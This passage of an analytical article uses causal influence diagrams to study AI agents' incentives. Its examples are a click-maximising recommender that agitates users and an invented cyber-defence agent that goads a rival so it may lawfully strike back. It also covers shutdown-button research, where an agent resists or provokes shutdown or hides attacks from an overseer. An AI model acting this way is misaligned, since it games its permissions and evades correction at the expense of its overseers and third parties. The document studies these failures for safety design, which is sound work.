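# Incentives to provoke attacks, analysed with causal influence diagrams

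## How causal influence diagrams show what an agent wants to influence

A rule that forbids an artificial agent to use force against others usually lets it strike back when someone attacks it or the people it protects. If force would get the agent something it could not get peacefully, an attack allows it to use force and make that gain, so an agent that pursues its goal competently has a reason to provoke one. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's utility. They can be used to check whether a particular design creates such a reason and what would remove it.

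Advocates of the rule in AI safety research tend to state it in terms of boundaries. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a local network's firewall or a national border. Critch argues that wars are almost entirely about violating or redrawing such boundaries, and that whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on whether the boundaries around human bodies, minds and territories hold. The researcher known as davidad hopes that respect for boundaries could serve as a minimal morality for the first very capable systems, so that they would not need to learn all of human ethics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin and davidad agree that protecting boundaries would secure much of what people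 mean by safety but not all of it, since clean air and water would probably need their own rules. In the same piece, davidad says he wants formal injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

In a February 2023 tweet collected in *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, davidad held that a world where powerful AIs with alien minds may arise needs a "night watchman" able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. *Protecting agent boundaries* lists better self-defence and advance commitments to retribution among the ways to prevent violations. In the comments, one reader objected that people have used almost every defensive weapon to strike inside someone else's boundary; another participant shared the worry but made an exception for encryption. The objection concerns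 what happens once an agent has the means of defence, but we must first ask what the agent will do to get permission to use force. Answering that requires tracing what the agent gains through each thing it can affect.

### Nodes, arrows and numbers

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system will do if training has made it good at maximising an objective. One of its two main examples is a content recommender, an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and whose objective is clicks. The designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising material to make the user's clicks more predictable.

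The diagram for this case has five nodes. The posts are the *decision node*, which the agent sets, and clicks are a *utility node*, which the agent maximises. The other three are *chance nodes*, variables that the agent does not set directly: the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions that the recommender can consult, and the influenced opinions that the user holds after reading. Every arrow stands for a causal influence. The original opinions influence both the model and the influenced opinions. The posts also influence the influenced opinions, and these two together determine the clicks. The arrow from the model to the posts is an *information link*, an arrow that ends at a decision and shows what the agent knows when it decides. A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly influence another. For example, no arrow leads from the posts to the original opinions,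 because the posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them. The arrows may not form a loop.

Everything so far describes structure and involves no numbers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) strictly separates this *graph* from the *model*, which adds the values each variable can take and how those values depend on the variable's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). That paper expressed the dependence as conditional probabilities. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with *structural functions*, which the 2021 paper also uses. A structural function computes a variable's value exactly from its parents and a private noise term, so all randomness comes from the noise terms, which are independent of one another. The result is a *structural causal influence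 model*, which lets one ask what the same user, with the same noise, would have thought after reading different posts.

Only the decision node has no function. The agent supplies one, called its *policy*, which maps what the agent observes (and a random draw, if it randomises) to a decision. A policy completes the model, so one can compute the expected utility. An *optimal policy* maximises expected utility. In this framework, statements about what an agent "wants" are statements about optimal policies and imply nothing about an inner life.

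This example illustrates the definitions with numbers that do not come from any of these papers. Suppose half of all users are excitable and half are placid, and the recommender's model is always correct about a user's type. Posts are either political or apolitical. Only excitable users become agitated, and only when they see political posts. Apolitical posts get 4 clicks from any user. Political posts get 7 clicks from an agitated user and 3 from a calm one. The optimal policy shows political posts to excitable users and apolitical posts to placid ones, which gets ½ × 7 + ½ × 4 = 5.5 clicks on average.

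### What the agent would change if it could

Suppose someone offered the recommender free control over one more variable. If it could earn more with that control than without, it has what Everitt and colleagues called in 2019 an *intervention incentive* on the variable. The 2021 paper uses an older name from decision analysis, positive *value of control*, and defines it for a variable $X$ by the inequality

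$$\max_{\pi} \mathrm{EU}(\pi) \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathrm{EU}(\pi, g)$$

The left side is the highest expected total utility (EU) that any policy $\pi$ can reach in the model as it is. The right side is the highest EU the agent can reach when it chooses both its policy and a new structural function $g$ for $X$, where $g$ may depend only on the existing parents of $X$.

If the recommender could make every user agitated, it would show everyone political posts and get 7 clicks per user. Since 7 exceeds 5.5, it has an intervention incentive on influenced opinions. It also has one on original opinions, because a population made up entirely of excitable users would yield 7 clicks per user.

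One can often tell from the graph alone, without any numbers, that such an incentive is possible. To apply the graphical criterion, one first deletes the information links from observations that are useless to the agent. An observation is useless if, given the agent's decision and everything else it observes, it carries no further information about any utility the decision can affect. A random session number would be an example if the recommender observed one. The resulting graph is the *minimal reduction* (called the reduced graph in 2019). The original graph admits an intervention incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the variable to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive.

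In the recommender's graph, the model of the user's opinions is a useful observation, so the step that removes information links from useless observations deletes nothing. Every chance node still has a directed path to clicks, so the graph admits an intervention incentive on all of them.

### What the agent can change through its own decision

Those nodes include the original opinions, which the recommender cannot influence. Carey and colleagues saw this as a shortcoming of the 2019 definition, because it covers events that the agent cannot bring about. In their example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They chose "intervention" because it suggests a change from outside the model, and they wanted to reserve "control" for variables downstream of a decision. They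 also thought the broader concept was useful for variables that the agent cannot influence in the model, because a model only approximates reality and the agent may find a way to influence them that its designers overlooked. But predicting what the agent will do through the causal paths in the diagram requires a narrower concept.

Carey and colleagues called their version a control incentive, and the 2021 paper renames it the *instrumental control incentive*. The definition has to separate two effects of the agent's decision. The posts affect clicks directly, since some are more clickable than others, and they also affect clicks by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the second effect, Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in the fourth post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, imagine giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through the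 variable in question, and the other influences it in every other way. If changing only the first copy makes a difference to utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the variable.

In symbols, write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the agent made decision $d$. Then $\mathrm{EU}(\pi, X_d \mid o)$ is the expected utility, once the agent has observed $o$, when it acts as its policy $\pi$ prescribes but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. This is a *nested counterfactual*, one hypothetical inside another. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$, in a situation where it observes $o$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some alternative decision $d$ gives

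$$\mathrm{EU}(\pi^*, X_d \mid o) \;\neq\; \mathrm{EU}(\pi^* \mid o)$$

With an excitable user, the optimal policy shows political posts, which agitate the user and lead to 7 expected clicks. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that apolitical posts would have left, they would stay calm and expected clicks would fall to 3. Because the two values differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on this user's opinions, and the agitation accounts for the 4 extra clicks. With a placid user, expected clicks are 4 in both cases, because no post changes that user's opinions. Within a single model, the recommender can therefore have this incentive in one situation and lack it in another.

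A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node. This criterion is simpler than the one for intervention incentives and doesn't require pruning the graph. In the recommender's graph, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path.

| Variable | Best expected clicks with free control of it (5.5 without) | Graph admits an intervention incentive | Graph admits an instrumental control incentive |
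|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 7 | Yes | No |
| Model of the opinions | 5.5 | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | 7 | Yes | Yes |

The criterion also suggests a fix. The recommender's incentive to influence opinions needs two links, from the posts to the opinions and from the opinions to the objective. Designers can hardly stop posts from affecting people, but they choose the objective. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose in the 2021 paper to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The influenced opinions then have no path to utility, and both incentives on them vanish. In the illustrative numbers, a correct model predicts 3 clicks on political posts and 4 on apolitical ones for a user who is still calm, so the recommender now shows everyone apolitical posts. As a result, real clicks drop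 from 5.5 to 4 on average.

The repair works only if the predictor really does describe the user as he or she was. Suppose its training data came from excitable users whom earlier political posts had already agitated. It would predict 7 clicks for political posts, and the recommender would go back to showing them, although the diagram no longer contains the offending path. Carey and colleagues give the general warning that the lack of an incentive on one variable has little practical meaning if another variable acts as its proxy. There is a second gap, which follows from the definition itself. Instrumental control incentives leave side effects out of account. If calm users happened to like political posts best, the repaired recommender would show them to everyone and agitate the excitable half, without gaining anything by the agitation. (*Path-specific objectives*, which count only the effects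 of an action that travel along chosen causal routes, are a later remedy from the same line of research.)

### What a path proves and what a missing path proves

These theorems are much stronger in one direction than in the other. When the path is missing, the agent has no incentive in any model with that graph. The proof for instrumental control has two cases. If no directed path leads from the decision to the variable, then for every setting of the noise the variable has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no directed path leads from the variable to utility, then utility is the same whatever value the variable takes. In both cases the nested counterfactual equals the ordinary utility, so the inequality fails. If the graph is right, a designer who removes the path therefore does not need to estimate probabilities or pay-offs to rule out the incentive.

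When the path is present, the theorem guarantees only that *some* choice of numbers for the graph produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues (2021) prove this by constructing an example. Each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else in the graph stays at 0, so utility equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. The optimal agent chooses 1. If the variable instead took the value it would have had under decision 0, utility would drop to 0. This is a valid model with the required graph, but a real recommender with the same graph need not resemble it.

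The graph admits an intervention incentive on the model of the user's opinions in the table above, since better information could improve the choice of posts. But the illustrative numbers do not produce this incentive, because the model is already perfect and control over it adds nothing to the 5.5 clicks.

Everitt and colleagues list the overestimate as a limitation in their 2019 paper. They cite Christopher Meek, who showed, roughly, that variables which an ordinary causal graph allows to depend on each other do so for almost every choice of probabilities. They thought a similar result was likely for incentives, which would make the overestimate rare, but they did not prove one. Such a result seems plausible for variables that act on utility directly, but doubtful for variables whose only use is information. For example, if apolitical posts earned 9 clicks from every user, the recommender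 would show them to everybody. Knowledge of the user would not help the recommender, even if all the click numbers changed slightly.

A path also doesn't show the direction of the incentive, because the definition of instrumental control requires only that two expectations differ, regardless of which is larger. A recommender that loses clicks when users become agitated, and so keeps them calm, has an instrumental control incentive on their opinions, and so does one that benefits from agitating them. The graph is the same in both cases, so predicting which way the agent will push requires numerical probabilities and utilities.

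The analysis also shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is, so it cannot rank a large incentive above a trivial one or weigh two routes with opposing effects. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021. They also noted that the method requires a known causal structure, but considered this less of a handicap than it sounds because the designers of an agent and its objective determine many of the arrows. That is fair for an arrow such as the one from clicks to reward, but less reassuring for arrows that depend on how other people react, which no designer sets.

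The theory also assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser. The 2019 paper calls this almost always unrealistic, but defends it as a limit that more capable systems approach. A second assumption is that the agent's beliefs match the world, since a single diagram can represent only one account of it. Incentives often depend as much on what the agent believes as on what is true.

### Turning two decisions into one

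The definitions and theorems above cover agents that decide once. In many problems, the agent decides at least twice. It acts, the world responds, and it acts again based on that response. The usual way to apply the theory to such a problem is to fix the policy for the later decision in advance. The later decision then becomes a chance node with the fixed policy as its structural function, which leaves only the earlier decision to analyse.

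Suppose the recommender chooses posts twice a day. In the morning every user is calm and clicks 3 times if shown political posts and 4 times if shown apolitical ones. Political posts shown in the morning agitate the excitable users during the day. In the evening the recommender observes the user's mood and chooses again. As before, political posts get 7 clicks from an agitated user and 3 from a calm one, while apolitical posts get 4 from either. The best evening rule is therefore to show political posts to agitated users and apolitical posts to calm ones.

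With that rule fixed, apolitical posts in the morning get 4 clicks from an excitable user and leave the user calm, so the rule picks apolitical posts in the evening and gets another 4, for a total of 8. Political posts get only 3 clicks in the morning but agitate the user, so the rule picks political posts in the evening and gets 7, for a total of 10. An optimal recommender therefore accepts one fewer click in the morning to agitate the user and get more clicks in the evening. The test for instrumental control gives the same result. If the morning posts stay political but the user has the mood that apolitical posts would have left, the total is 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 10. The causal path runs from the morning posts to the user's mood, then to the evening posts and the evening clicks.

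Whether the recommender has an incentive to agitate people depends on the rule assumed for its later choice. If it had to show apolitical posts every evening, political posts in the morning would bring 3 + 4 = 7, compared with 8 for apolitical ones, so it would gain nothing by agitating anyone. Restricting the second choice here removes the incentive from the first, without changing the reward for clicks.

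Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback of fixing the later policy. The incentive definitions compare the actual world with a hypothetical one in which the agent has more control, and a sensible later policy might differ between the two. They describe an alternative that treats the agent's whole plan, morning rule and evening rule together, as one decision. This avoids assuming that the later policy stays fixed, but no longer shows which of the two choices an incentive belongs to. It also works only if there is a single agent. When another party makes choices based on what it expects the first agent to do, holding the other party's behaviour fixed can give the wrong answer, and the analysis requires diagrams with several agents.

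## A defence agent that may use force only when attacked

In this example, an AI agent protects a company's network under a *defence permission*, a rule that lets it use force if, and only if, a rival has attacked it. The rival could be a competing firm or a criminal group, and force means disabling the server from which the rival operates. The agent first chooses an action, the rival then attacks it or leaves it alone, and the agent then decides how to respond. No published paper seems to have applied causal influence diagrams to a permission of this kind, so the example and its numbers are invented for illustration. The definitions are those of Everitt and colleagues.

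### The agent's choices and the two paths

The agent first chooses whether to keep quiet or *goad* the rival. If the agent keeps quiet, the rival attacks with probability 0.1. Goading raises this probability to 0.6 but takes effort that lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. It covers anything that makes an attack more likely, such as probing the rival's systems, mocking it in public or leaving a poorly protected machine where the rival will find it. For now the two probabilities are fixed, so the rival does not reason about what the agent is planning.

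If no attack comes, the outcome is worth 0 to the agent. The agent loses 10 if it leaves an attack unanswered. Disabling the server cuts the attack short and reduces the loss to 2. It also weakens the rival, which brings the agent a gain, $g$, the most important number in the example.

The diagram has one decision node, the agent's conduct, and three chance nodes: the attack, permission to use force, and the use of force. Its three utility nodes are the effort of provoking an attack, the damage, and the gain. Arrows run from conduct to the effort and the attack, from the attack to the damage and permission, and from permission to the use of force. The use of force has arrows to the damage, which it reduces, and to the gain.

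Whether to use force is a second decision. The method described earlier turns it into a chance node by fixing the agent's rule, which here is to disable the server whenever the permission allows it. After an attack, force saves 8 and brings $g$, so this rule is best whether or not the agent goaded the rival. It is also best in all the hypothetical situations considered below, so the usual drawback of fixing a later policy does not arise.

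Two routes lead from the agent's conduct through the attack to its utility:

- The *damage path* runs conduct → attack → damage. Along this path, each attack costs the agent 10.
- The *permission path* runs conduct → attack → permission → force, and from there to the two things force brings, the averted damage and the gain. Along this path, each attack is worth 8 + $g$.

The damage path gives the agent a reason to avoid attacks, and the permission path gives it a reason to seek them. Together they make an attack worth $g$ − 2 to the agent, so it benefits from being attacked when $g$ is above 2 and is worse off when $g$ is below 2.

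### When goading pays

An agent with no permission to use force bears the full loss of 10 whenever the rival attacks. Its expected utility is 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0 if it keeps quiet and 0.6 × (−10) − 0.5 = −6.5 if it goads the rival, so it has a strong incentive not to provoke an attack.

With the permission and $g$ = 0, an attack is worth −2. Keeping quiet gives 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and goading gives 0.6 × (−2) − 0.5 = −1.7, so the agent still keeps quiet. With $g$ = 8, an attack is worth 6. Keeping quiet gives 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and goading gives 0.6 × 6 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the agent goads.

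| Design | Keep quiet | Goad | Optimal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | −1.0 | −6.5 | Keep quiet |
| Permission, $g$ = 0 | −0.2 | −1.7 | Keep quiet |
| Permission, $g$ = 8 | 0.6 | 3.1 | Goad |

The agent in the last row follows its rule and uses force against the rival's server only when attacked, so an auditor who examined only its uses of force would find nothing wrong. But it provokes six times as many attacks as a quiet agent would suffer.

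The same comparison works for any numbers. Let $p_0$ be the probability of an attack if the agent keeps quiet and $p_1$ the probability if it goads. Let $V_A$ be the agent's utility when the rival attacks and the agent makes its best permitted response, $V_0$ its utility in peace, and $c$ the cost of goading. Then

$$\mathrm{EU}(\text{quiet}) = p_0 V_A + (1-p_0)V_0$$

$$\mathrm{EU}(\text{goad}) = p_1 V_A + (1-p_1)V_0 - c$$

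Subtracting the first line from the second shows that goading pays exactly when

$$(p_1 - p_0)(V_A - V_0) > c$$

The agent has an incentive to goad if the rise in the probability of an attack, multiplied by how much better an attack is than peace, exceeds the utility lost by goading. In the example both the rise and the loss are 0.5, so an attack has to be better than peace by more than 1. Since an attack is worth $g$ − 2 and peace is worth 0, the agent has an incentive to goad when $g$ is above 3.

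The threshold for $g$ depends on the other numbers, including the value of peace. If goading raised the probability of an attack to 0.9, any $g$ above 2.625 would make it worthwhile, and if goading were also free, any $g$ above 2 would. If the rival were steadily taking the company's customers, so that peace was worth −3 while the value of an attack stayed the same, any positive $g$ would make goading worthwhile.

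The condition also implies that provocation is worthwhile only if force gives the agent some benefit it could not have had otherwise. The ability to limit damage is not enough. If force only reduces the harm of an attack, even a perfect defence leaves the agent no better off than it would have been in peace, so $V_A$ cannot exceed $V_0$.

A permission to limit damage can still make an agent careless. Without the permission, goading leaves the agent 5.5 worse off than keeping quiet. With the permission and $g$ = 0, it leaves the agent only 1.5 worse off. Suppose the conduct that angers the rival were useful for some unrelated reason, gaining the agent 2 instead of losing it 0.5. An agent without the permission would get −6 + 2 = −4 from it, compared with −1.0 for keeping quiet, and would refrain. With the permission and $g$ = 0, it would get −1.2 + 2 = 0.8, compared with −0.2, and would go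 ahead. An attack would still leave it 2 worse off, but that loss is now too small to deter it. Economists call this moral hazard when insurance makes people take less care. The remedy for deliberate provocation is to remove the gain from force, but here there is no such gain, so a different remedy is needed.

### What defenders may do, and where a gain could come from

In practice, $g$ depends on what the agent can do to the rival, which published designs for autonomous defence agents keep rather limited. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) describe an agent for NATO's military networks in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. They assume that enemy software has infiltrated the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone while jamming prevents contact with human experts, so the agent has to find and destroy the software by itself. Rules of engagement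 govern its destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, and it may take them only on the computer where it resides. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) extends the idea to systems such as self-driving cars and calls the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". When there is no time to plan, Kott expects the agent to fall back on simple rules that tie an action to a condition, much like the rule for disabling the server.

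An agent confined to its own side can reduce the damage an attack does, but it has few ways to weaken the attacker, so its $g$ should be close to 0. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes a trick for which $g$ should also be close to 0. Researchers at Tracebit placed text beside passwords and keys, telling an attacking AI agent to do something its safety rules forbid, and this often made the agent stop. The trick would not work against an agent without such rules.

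Pressure is growing to let defences act without waiting for a person. An FBI campaign that began on 30 November 2026 urges organisations to "defend at machine speed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. The head of the FBI's cyber division said that attackers using an automated tool had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Such speed is a reason to automate responses, but it leaves open whose machines those responses may affect.

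The main distinction in US law is between defending your own network and acting outside it. Companies may monitor their networks and block malicious traffic there, while "hacking back" typically means acting on someone else's network, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, bars victims from hacking back, writes Stener in *Delegating Hacking Back*. The Cipher Brief's *The Forty-Year Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* objects that a hospital's security chief who watches stolen data leave the network may record the theft and call the FBI, but commits a federal crime if she reaches one step beyond the network to interrupt the transfer. A bill to change this, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, was introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but never received a floor vote. Stener attributes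 Congress's reluctance to concerns about foreign policy, legal immunity and the difficulty of identifying the attacker.

A lawyer told Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* that it is legally unclear whether a company may use a file that reports its location after being stolen, but that using the file to cause damage looks more like hacking back. Companies have disrupted criminal infrastructure with a court's approval. Mondaq's *Private Sector Hackers* cites Google's action against a proxy network, announced in January 2026, and another technology company's action in 2020 against TrickBot, a service that sold access to hijacked computers. A private defence agent that obeys the law and has no such approval is therefore in the same position towards the rival's server as the agent without permission.

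In August 2026 the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered a federal programme under which vetted US companies may disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Each company needs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security, and the programme's directors must approve every operation in writing before it starts. They may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum does not change the anti-hacking laws, as KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) points out.

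An attack by itself gives the company no right to strike, so this is not a defence permission in the sense used here. But an attack on a client might supply the case for an operation, because the memorandum lets participating companies collect threat information from private clients in order to propose "responsive" operations. Whether a company would then have a reason to welcome attacks depends largely on what it earns from an operation, and nobody has decided that yet. In September, Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, described compensation as still to be determined, and in mid-October DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that payment remained unresolved.

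If the law did allow an agent to strike back, $g$ could come from several places:

- **A weakened competitor.** If the rival sells a competing service, its customers may switch while its server is down.
- **Seized resources.** Privateers, the licensed raiders of the age of sail, lived off the ships and cargo they captured. A bill introduced in August 2025, which Rudolph describes, would revive their licences, called letters of marque, for companies that pursue cybercriminals abroad. The digital counterpart of captured cargo might be cryptocurrency, data or computing power.
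- **Fewer attacks later.** If the rival's attacks would otherwise have cost the company 1 a month, putting its server out of action for eight months is worth 8. This gain is entirely defensive, and yet it can be large enough to make provocation pay.
- **Reputation and contracts.** An executive at the security company Illumio told IT Brew's *Should the private sector be able to hack foreign cybercriminals?* that firms might join the federal programme partly for the publicity. A former Defense Department staffer told KMUW that they might see it as a way to get resources from the government.
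- **A reward for repelled attacks.** Developers might give the agent a bonus for every attack it defeats, because successful defence is what they want from it.

The last of these is probably the easiest to create by accident. Suppose disabling the server brings the company no gain, but the agent's training objective adds a bonus of 8 for each attack repelled. The agent then goads, because goading raises its own score from 0.6 to 3.1, even though it lowers the company's expected result from −0.2 to −1.7.

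Other consequences of force can lower $g$. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* warns that an attacker may retaliate, which can start a cycle of escalating attacks, and that a counterattack may damage connected systems uninvolved in the original attack. Expected retaliation lowers $g$ if the agent would suffer the resulting harm. Damage to uninvolved systems lowers $g$ only if the designers included that damage in the agent's objective.

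### What the two incentives reveal about the attack

The agent has an intervention incentive on the attack if it could do better by deciding whether the attack happens. With $g$ = 0, the best it can do without this control is −0.2, by keeping quiet. With control, it would prevent the attack and get 0, so control is worth 0.2. With $g$ = 8, the best it can do without control is 3.1. With control, it would keep quiet, avoid the loss from goading, and make the rival attack every time. It would then get 6, so control is worth 2.9.

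The agent has the incentive in both cases, although it prefers no attack in the first and a certain attack in the second. At $g = 2$, an attack and peace are equally good for the agent, so it gains nothing from control and has no incentive. Telling whether the agent would provoke or prevent an attack requires looking at how it would use that control.

An agent that wants to be attacked does not always provoke an attack. At $g$ = 2.5 an attack is worth 0.5 to the agent, and control over whether it happens would raise the agent's utility from 0.05 to 0.5. But goading would yield only 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the agent keeps quiet.

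The instrumental control incentive depends on what the agent can influence. The test keeps the agent's optimal conduct and its cost, but gives the attack the probability it would have had under the other conduct. With $g$ = 0 the agent keeps quiet and expects −0.2. If attacks were as likely as they are after goading, it would expect 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. With $g$ = 8 the agent goads and expects 3.1. If attacks were as likely as they are when it keeps quiet, it would expect 0.1 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The two values differ in both cases, so the agent has the incentive in both.

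| $g$ | Worth of an attack | Optimal conduct | Value of controlling the attack | Expected utility, and what it becomes with the other conduct's attack probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | Keep quiet | 0.2 | −0.2 → −1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | Keep quiet | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | Keep quiet | 0.45 | 0.05 → 0.3 |
| 8 | 6 | Goad | 2.9 | 3.1 → 0.1 |

An auditor who finds an instrumental control incentive on the attack therefore cannot tell whether the agent is trying to prevent attacks or provoke them. Checking whether utility rises or falls in the test does not help either, because it falls both at $g$ = 0 and at $g$ = 8. Each time, the agent has already chosen the conduct that gives it the attack probability it prefers, so switching to the other probability lowers its utility.

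The graphical criterion is even less informative, because the damage path alone satisfies it. It would flag even the agent without permission to use force, which does all it can to avoid attacks. Almost any useful defence agent will have such a path, since it can hardly protect a network unless its actions affect attacks and its objective counts the damage they cause.

The direction of the incentive can be found by always calculating the effect of switching from keeping quiet to goading, and keeping its sign. Everitt and colleagues note that their incentive corresponds to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of an action's effect that travels through a particular variable. Here the effect of goading through the attack is 0.5 × ($g$ − 2), which is −1.0 at $g$ = 0 and +3.0 at $g$ = 8. Subtracting the 0.5 penalty for goading gives −1.5 and +2.5, the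 differences between goading and keeping quiet in the earlier table.

The same method separates the two paths. Goading brings 0.5 more attacks on average, so its effect along the damage path is 0.5 × (−10) = −5, whatever $g$ is. Its effect along the permission path is 0.5 × (8 + $g$), which is +4 at $g$ = 0 and +8 at $g$ = 8. The incentive to provoke therefore comes entirely from the permission path, and the agent does better by goading once the gain along that path exceeds the combined loss from the damage and from goading itself.

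Now suppose that goading does not affect the rival, who attacks with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The diagram then has no arrow from conduct to attack, so no path runs from the agent's conduct through the attack. The instrumental control incentive is therefore absent for every value of $g$. The agent keeps quiet, because goading would lower its utility by 0.5 without making an attack more likely.

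The intervention incentive remains, however, because the attack still affects utility. At $g$ = 0, control over the attack is worth 0.2, as before. At $g$ = 8, the agent's expected utility is now only 0.6 without this control and 6 if it can make the rival attack, so the value of control rises from 2.9 to 5.4. Such an agent is harmless only as long as it finds no method its designers overlooked for provoking an attack.

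## Changing what the agent gains from being attacked

An agent benefits from goading a rival when the extra attacks this causes, multiplied by how much better an attack is for the agent than peace, exceed the direct loss from goading. A designer has little control over how the rival reacts, but can change the agent's objective so that an attack is worth less to it. With a gain from force of $g$ = 8, the unmodified agent goads, because goading yields 3.1 and keeping quiet yields 0.6. Adding a penalty to the objective can reverse that choice, but the effect depends heavily on whether the penalty applies to using force or to being attacked.

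### A charge on the use of force

Suppose the designer subtracts $g$ from the agent's utility each time it uses permitted force. This cancels the gain of 8, so the agent is in the same position as one with $g = 0$. If an attack comes, the agent still defends the network, because its utility is −2 if it does and −10 if it leaves the attack unanswered. But it keeps quiet rather than goading, because keeping quiet has an expected utility of −0.2 and goading has one of −1.7.

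Both incentives on the attack remain, as they do at $g$ = 0, but they are now incentives to prevent it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a related concept that does specify a direction. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. An agent whose use of force lowers its reward has no instrumental goal to cause an attack.

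### A charge on the attack

The designer could instead subtract 6 after every attack, however the agent responds. Answering an attack with force then gives 8 − 2 − 6 = 0, the same as peace. Keeping quiet gives 0 and goading gives −0.5, so this agent keeps quiet as well.

The diagram gains a utility node for the charge, with an arrow from the attack. The damage path and the permission path remain, so the graph still admits an instrumental control incentive on the attack. For these numbers, though, the incentive is gone, because the effect of goading is −5 along the damage path, +8 along the permission path and −3 through the charge, which adds up to 0. The agent would also gain nothing from controlling the attack. It is indifferent to whether the rival attacks, and it refrains from goading only because doing so lowers its utility by 0.5.

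An unrelated benefit can easily outweigh that reason. Suppose the conduct that angers the rival also brings a benefit of 1, for example because the agent publishes an analysis of the rival's methods that wins the company new customers. The indifferent agent then gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from goading and 0 from keeping quiet, so it goads. It would do the same if publication made an attack certain. The agent that is penalised for using force gets −1.7 + 1 = −0.7 from goading and −0.2 from keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet.

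| Design, with $g$ = 8 | Attack answered with force | Attack left unanswered | Keep quiet | Goad | Goad with an unrelated benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 6 | −10 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Charge of 8 on force | −2 | −10 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Charge of 6 on any attack | 0 | −16 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two charges also affect what the agent does once the rival has attacked. Suppose an attack does no damage but still triggers the defence permission. An agent charged 8 for using force gains nothing by disabling the server, because the charge cancels the gain of 8. The indifferent agent has already incurred its charge, so it still gains 8 by disabling the server, and it does so even though this protects nothing.

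An agent charged only for force would still provoke an attack if doing so brought an unrelated benefit above 1.5, whereas an agent with no permission would need more than 5.5. Any effective defence makes an agent careless in this way. Charging 8 for force and another 8 for every attack would correct this. An attack would again be worth −10, as it is to the agent without permission, and force would still beat submission (−10 against −18). However, an agent that loses this much from attacks also has more to gain by hiding them from whoever computes the charge.

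### The shutdown button

The idea of making an agent indifferent to an event comes from research on how to switch AI systems off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would respond by seizing the detonator. If it did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to interfere with them.

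Armstrong achieves this by correcting the agent's utility in every world where the event happens. He subtracts the utility the agent expects if the event occurs and adds the utility it expects if the event does not occur. The defence agent expects 6 after an attack and 0 in peace, so the correction is −6 + 0 = −6, the same deduction used above. Armstrong preferred events whose probability the agent could not change, such as a quantum measurement, but the defence agent can influence whether its rival attacks. He also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might not stay indifferent.

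*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the correction to a shutdown button that the agent can influence. The agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function $U_N$, which applies unless the button is pressed, and a shutdown function $U_S$, which then rewards it for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that a badly set reward for shutdown gives the agent a reason to interfere. If the reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, and might deliberately cause harm to alarm the programmers into pressing it. This second failure is goading, with the programmers in the rival's place.

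Their remedy adds a correction term to the shutdown utility:

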